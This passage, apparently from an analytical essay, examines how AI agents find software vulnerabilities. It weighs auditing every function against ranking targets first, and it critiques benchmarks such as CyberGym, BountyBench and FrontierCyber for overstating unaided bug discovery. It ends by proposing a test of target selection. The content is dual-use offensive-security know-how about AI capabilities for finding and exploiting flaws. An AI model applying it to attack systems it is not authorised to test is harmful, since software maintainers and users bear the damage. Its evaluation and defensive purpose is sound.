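Maintainers have little spare time to check and patch vulnerabilities. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the team handling vulnerability records for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work for almost three weeks in September and October 2026. Unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching for those projects, so spending more on models can't easily increase the time available for it.

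The cost of checking reports changes the earlier example considerably. Suppose 5% of audited functions produce a report, and each report takes half an hour to check, at $100 an hour. The 5% figure is low, since Antaeus with Opus 4.7 raised 28 false alarms for every 100 functions it analysed.

| Audit | Models | Checking | Bugs found | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every function | $5,000 | $25,000 | 5 | $6,000 |
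| Top 10% | $510 | $2,500 | 3.5 | $860 |
| The other 90%, audited afterwards | $4,500 | $22,500 | 1.5 | $18,000 |

Ranking now saves about $27,000 instead of $4,490, mostly in people's time. High-ranked functions probably cause more false alarms than ordinary ones, which would reduce the saving.

### The case for auditing everything

The best argument for exhaustive auditing is that models are getting cheaper. Fort scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel with a very small model for less than $100. If the audit in the example cost half a cent per function instead of 50 cents, a full audit would cost only $50 in model time. Ranking would still lower the cost per bug, but few people would accept missing 30% of the bugs to save $35.

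Exhaustive auditing also protects against errors in the ranking. Rankers and other auditors both favour code that looks dangerous, so if one ranker skips some code, everyone else has probably skipped it too. An attacker needs only one flaw in that code, and a defender who audits everything doesn't have to guess which harmless-looking function contains it.

Automatic checks could also remove much of the human work. Sanitizers already confirm memory errors without human help, and Cloudflare's agents write and run programs to prove their findings. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that an engineer can verify a report right away if it comes with a working exploit. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes Anthropic as saying that leaving out human review will "enable faster and more frequent scanning".

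This argument is strong for memory errors, where a crash largely confirms the bug, but much weaker for other flaws. For example, no sanitizer can detect that a read-only user has wrongly been allowed to change a timeout, so somebody has to work out what the software is supposed to allow.

Cheaper models also reduce the total cost only modestly. In the example with checking, auditing the lower-ranked 90% costs $18,000 per bug. Cutting the price of the audit a hundredfold only lowers this to about $15,000, because people still have to check 450 reports. If automatic checks also removed nine tenths of those reports without losing any real bugs, the cost would fall to about $1,500. Whether to audit everything therefore depends more on how well automatic checks can reject false reports than on the price of the audit.

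After a cheap pass over all the code, an agent still has to choose what to examine further. Fort and RoboDuck both had to rank the suspected flaws from their first passes. Ranking suspected flaws is probably better than ranking unexamined functions, since the ranker can use the first pass's findings about each piece of code. But a real flaw ranked too low still gets no further attention.

A low price per function can also mean a shallow audit. Fort's small model read each file once, while Cloudflare's estimate works out to a thousand agent sessions for a repository of 100,000 lines. As models improve, auditors will probably spend some of the savings on longer investigations that find harder bugs, and they will have to decide which code to investigate at that length.

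For memory errors, the most sensible plan at current prices is probably to scan all the code with a cheap model, use the results to choose what stronger agents examine closely, and use a sanitizer to reject most of the false alarms. For logic flaws, Antaeus's results support ranking the functions before any close reading, since even its small selection produced about 100 false alarms for every known flaw it found. In both cases, it would be worth spending part of the budget on a random sample of low-ranked code to check that skipping the rest is safe.

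## What success at reproducing known bugs shows about choosing targets

AI companies often use benchmarks of known bugs to measure how well their models find vulnerabilities, because a program can score the results. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the best known of these benchmarks, uses 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects, taken from the records of OSS-Fuzz. An agent normally receives the source code of the vulnerable version and a short description of the bug. It succeeds if it writes an input that crashes that version but not the repaired one.

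In 2025 the best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* gives a score of 84.5% for Claude Code running GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. It is tempting to conclude that these models could find unknown bugs about as well. The argument would go like this:

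1. An agent can't reproduce a described bug without locating it.
2. Locating a bug from a description takes the same skill as locating one without a description.
3. Other software can cheaply supply everything else that the benchmark provides.
4. A high score therefore predicts that an agent will find bugs unaided.

### How much a description gives away

CyberGym's descriptions are short, with a median of 24 words, but informative. They come from the messages developers wrote when they fixed the bugs. Wang and colleagues removed bugs whose messages were too vague, then checked 150 of the remaining descriptions by hand and found that only six lacked the detail needed to locate the bug.

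In one successful run, the description named both a function that reads MNG animations and the kind of data block it mishandled. The agent spent its first four steps searching the source for those words and reading the results, then spent the rest of the run building a file that was valid except for one damaged block. Because it found the bug mostly by text search, its success is weak evidence of whether it would have suspected that function without the description.

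The best reply is that finding the function is only part of locating a bug. The agent must also work out how input reaches the function and what makes it fail, as it would for an unknown bug. The description didn't remove much of this work, since GPT-4.1 made about 30 file searches per task with a description and 32 without one.

But an agent does most of this work after it has chosen a target, so agents can score higher without getting better at choosing. The 2025 agents succeeded on only about 10% of the bugs whose known triggering inputs were longer than 100 bytes, and did best when the input was under 10 bytes. Some of the rise to 83% could therefore have come from agents getting better at building long, complicated inputs.

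### Taking the description away

CyberGym has four levels of difficulty, each of which adds to what the agent received at the level below:

| Level | What the agent receives | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable source code | Searching for unknown bugs |
| 1 | A description of the bug | Working from a public report |
| 2 | The crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed | Working from a report that gives the exact location |
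| 3 | The patch and the repaired source code | Studying a fix that many users haven't installed |

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the bugs at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, so the description made success about 2.7 times as likely. The crash trace and the patch each raised its success rate well above 9.4%. All the published scores above 80% are from level 1, and depthfirst, which sells security tools, notes that companies still mostly publish results from that level.

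Level 0 is stricter than it looks, though, because Wang and colleagues told agents to stop once they had crashed the program but gave credit only for the recorded bug. An agent that found a different vulnerability would usually stop there and fail.

A newer benchmark separates the two outcomes. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, gave agents 920 vulnerable programs without descriptions and asked them to find a bug, trigger it and fix it. They also gave the agents a separate patching test, in which they supplied the crash and the input that caused it. Unless the table says otherwise, each attempt had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes:

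| Model | Fixed the bug when given the crash | Found a crash without a description | Found a crash and fixed it | Fix also covered the recorded bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 68% | 66% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 47% | 44% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 40% | 38% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 86% | 66% | 63% | 26% |

At level 1 of the original benchmark, Opus 4.6 reproduced 67% of the bugs, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Without a description, it dealt with the recorded bug only 26% of the time, even with no spending limit. The tests use different tasks and budgets, but removing the description seems to make a particular bug much harder to find without stopping the model from finding others.

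An auditor would usually be happy to find any serious bug, so these results support the argument better than GPT-4.1's 3.5% does. However, any crash that a sanitizer detects counts, even a minor one. It is also unclear whether the agents received a description of the vulnerability. Shi and colleagues write that a typical successful run began with the agent picking function names out of one, but their published prompt doesn't include any. The passage may describe a different version of the test.

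Removing the spending limit raised the share of programs that Opus 4.6 crashed from 40% to 66%, but raised its score at patching a supplied crash by less than two points. Opus 4.6 evidently spent most of the money finding the bug and building an input to trigger it. Choosing better places to look might save some of that money, but the scores don't show how much it spent reading the wrong code.

### When the rankings disagree

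BountyBench covers a wider range of bugs. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used 40 bugs from 25 real systems, for which companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. The agents received no hint, the type of weakness, the type and the title of the original report, or the full report. These are the results for four of the eight agents, with up to three attempts at each task:

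| Agent | Bugs found with no hint | Bugs exploited with the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Codex, o3 | 5 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The agent that found the most bugs unaided ranked fourth at exploiting bugs that had been described to it. Across all eight agents, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.15. This weakens the argument, but no agent found more than five bugs, so one or two lucky runs could have changed the order. The scoring also gave no credit for most bugs outside the benchmark's list. The models date from 2025, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

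Other results suggest that the same models do well at both tasks. Wang and colleagues ran two models at level 0 on current versions of 431 projects. GPT-5, which had scored 22.0% at level 1 on a sample of the tasks, found 22 zero-days, and GPT-4.1 found seven. They conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models aren't enough to show this, since their rankings on the two tasks would match half the time by chance.

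Results from Anthropic's models add a little more evidence that a higher CyberGym score seems to go with more discoveries, at least when someone has supplied the entry points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same scores, 65% and 67%, and Carlini and colleagues report that they caused similar numbers of crashes in current OSS-Fuzz projects. Mythos Preview did much better on both tests.

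### What else the benchmarks supply

Even without a description, the agents in CyberGym-E2E get a lot of help. Their prompt states that the code contains a vulnerability, lists the kinds of memory error to look for, and instructs them to find the fuzzing harness and trace the code from there. On the scale of help described earlier, they start with a harness rather than a whole repository. They have no more choice about where to look than agents at level 0. depthfirst describes the benchmark as going beyond that level, which is true of the amount of work, since agents also have to write a patch.

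A system could provide some of this help itself. The 431 projects had 1,748 harnessed programs, or about four each. Running an agent on every one, with a limit of $10 per run, would cost at most $17,480. So for projects that already have harnesses, trying every harnessed program is a reasonable substitute for choosing among them. Other projects would need harnesses written first, which agents have become fairly good at doing.

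A system could also try several types of bug in turn. In BountyBench, telling the eight agents the type of weakness raised the total value of the bugs they found from $9,700 to $18,705. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard catalogue has fewer than 1,000 types, so an agent could in principle try every one. But searching each program for every type would be expensive, and each search could add false alarms. A short list of likely types would be more practical, though someone would have to choose them.

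No software can supply the knowledge that there is a bug to find. An agent that knows a bug exists has a reason to keep going after its first ideas fail. The old versions in CyberGym-E2E are also likely to have more bugs than current ones, because they predate years of fixes. Opus 4.6 crashed 40% of them with a $10 limit. In Anthropic's test on current OSS-Fuzz projects, the same model caused about 250 of the milder crashes in roughly 7,000 runs, or fewer than 4%. The budgets may have differed, but a tenfold drop is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a discovery rate.

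Both CyberGym benchmarks also take their bugs from OSS-Fuzz, so they contain only bugs that fuzzing found. They can't show whether an agent would notice code that fuzzers miss, or a missing permission check that never causes a crash.

### Whether the models remember the bugs

These bugs are all public, so a model may have read about them during training. Wang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both found no significant difference between bugs published before and after the models' training data ended. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% on older bugs and 18.8% on newer ones, while GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% and 13.0%. GPT-5.2's drop could be due to chance, but the newer sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

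GPT-4.1 reproduced eight of the 142 newer CyberGym bugs when given a description and five when not. The description seems to help less here than on the whole benchmark, but there are too few successes to conclude much from the difference.

The JavaScript study provides the strongest evidence against memory as the explanation. It used 40 real applications whose vulnerabilities became public only after the models' release, and Claude Code found all of those vulnerabilities. But the applications averaged about 37,000 lines, roughly a tenth of the median CyberGym codebase. An agent can read much of a program that size, so it has less need to choose its targets well.

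Companies are also replacing the older benchmarks. Vals AI, which tests models, built a similar benchmark from bugs collected after CyberGym's. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had nearly saturated their own benchmarks. depthfirst found that some failures among high-scoring results on CyberGym came from bug descriptions that didn't match the patches, or from inputs that triggered a different bug. The difference between scores of 90% and 95% may therefore have little to do with skill at finding bugs.

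### Reports on the newest models

Anthropic and OpenAI both report large gains in their newest models' hacking abilities, but most of their tests don't measure how well a model chooses where to look. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them the strongest cybersecurity models the company had released, and lists four tests on which Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5. Three of them, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a test on Firefox 147, measure how well a model exploits known bugs. ExploitGym has 898 of these bugs, according to Anthropic. The fourth is the OSS-Fuzz test, which gives the model entry points.

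Epoch AI made a similar distinction about the earlier Mythos Preview. It considered the model a big advance at exploiting flaws, but thought it was unclear how much better the model was at discovering them in practice.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) has more direct evidence of discovery. Astra is the first model to receive OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, which means that, with suitable tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also found two zero-days during a test on 20 known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. But people had chosen all of these targets, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the experts suggested components to examine.

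The most relevant test is FrontierCyber, by the security company Irregular. It gives a model a real system and a goal, such as running code on a server, without planting a flaw or laying out a route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these results alongside a set of narrower tasks:

| Model | Narrow tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, average success | FrontierCyber challenges solved |
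|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 34 of 226 (15%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Sol's results show that a high score on narrow tasks can greatly overstate success on open ones. Astra's improvement is impressive and included zero-days in a widely used database and a browser's JavaScript engine. But a model could solve some challenges with a known flaw, so 38% is not the rate at which Astra discovers new flaws. A challenge's goal can also narrow the search. In one challenge, the model had to change text messages on a phone without permission, so it could focus on the parts of the phone that store and protect messages.

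Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI reports working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts may have helped the model more.

Government evaluators have also used CyberGym. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, part of a test library that the UK government publishes, reports a May 2026 run of GPT-4.1 on all 1,507 tasks. The run used level 1, so the agent had a description of every bug.

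### A test of target selection alone

In the benchmarks so far, an agent can fail because it looked in the wrong place, because it misread the right code, or because it couldn't build an input. A better test would score the choice of code separately. Researchers could run it as follows:

1. Collect repositories that the models can't have seen, such as private company code, and include some with no known vulnerabilities.
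2. Give the agent the source code and ordinary development tools, but no harness, description or type of bug, and no assurance that there is anything to find.
3. Give it a fixed budget to look around, then have it rank every function. Save this ranking before any audit begins.
4. Put the same functions in random order, and have experienced auditors choose their own targets within a set time.
5. Take functions from the top of each list until each selection has the same number of lines. Mix the selections together and have a single auditing system examine every function with equal effort.
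6. Have people confirm the findings, then count the distinct vulnerabilities from each list and record their severity.

The auditing system shouldn't be told which list a function came from, or it might audit some lists more thoroughly than others. Its weaknesses would then affect all the lists, so a large difference in yield would mostly reflect the choice of code. The lists should also match in lines of code, because rankers tend to favour long functions. A fourth list chosen by simple rules like those of Kawakoya and colleagues would be useful.

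If researchers save a ranking only at the start, they can't credit the agent for changing its mind as it learns about the program, as good auditors do. They could let the agent continue its own audit afterwards and save a new ranking at intervals. They should also record which files it opens, since free-roaming agents like those in the Antaeus experiments don't always follow a ranking.

The test would need many vulnerabilities. If a ranking kept 6 out of 10, its true recall could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. If it kept 60 out of 100, the range would be about 50% to 70%.

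A rougher version would take very little work. The median repository in CyberGym-E2E has 1,811 files, and the median fix changes one of them. Before each run, researchers could have the agent rank the files without seeing the harness, then check where the repaired file ranked. This would measure ranking recall on hundreds of bugs without any extra auditing, though only for bugs that fuzzers can find and that models may remember. It would also make systems easier to compare. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that their evaluation methods were often not comparable.

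### Why unknown bugs make recall hard to measure

Calculating a ranking's true recall requires knowing how many vulnerable functions the program contains. Researchers can substitute known bugs, but that favours a ranker that only picks code with a reputation for being buggy. A ranker that correctly picks out a neglected component will score badly until somebody audits that component.

Planting bugs, as the AI Cyber Challenge did, gives a known number to find, but the result then depends on where the organisers thought a bug would be plausible. Waiting for more bugs to be discovered can take years.

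Another method is to estimate the total from two separate audits. Suppose one finds 20 vulnerabilities, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second audit found half of what the first one found, so it may have found about half of everything, which suggests a total of about 30:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

This works only if the audits are independent. Two language models will probably both find the obvious bugs and miss the subtle ones. The overlap between their findings is then too large, which makes the estimated total number of bugs too low and the ranking's recall look better than it is.

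Auditing a random sample of low-ranked code avoids that problem, but the sample has to be large. Suppose a ranking leaves out 4,750 functions, and auditors closely examine a random 500 of them and find one vulnerability. The best estimate is that the ranking missed nine or ten vulnerabilities, but the result is consistent with anything from one to about 50. If the auditors overlook half of the vulnerabilities in the code they examine, the best estimate doubles.

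Comparing the recall of two rankings is easier than measuring the recall of either one, because the comparison doesn't require knowing the total number of vulnerable functions. If an agent's list includes 30 vulnerable functions and a random list of the same length includes five, the agent's recall is six times as high. But the comparison covers only vulnerabilities that the auditing system can recognise, so researchers would learn little about how well the agent chooses code with subtler flaws.
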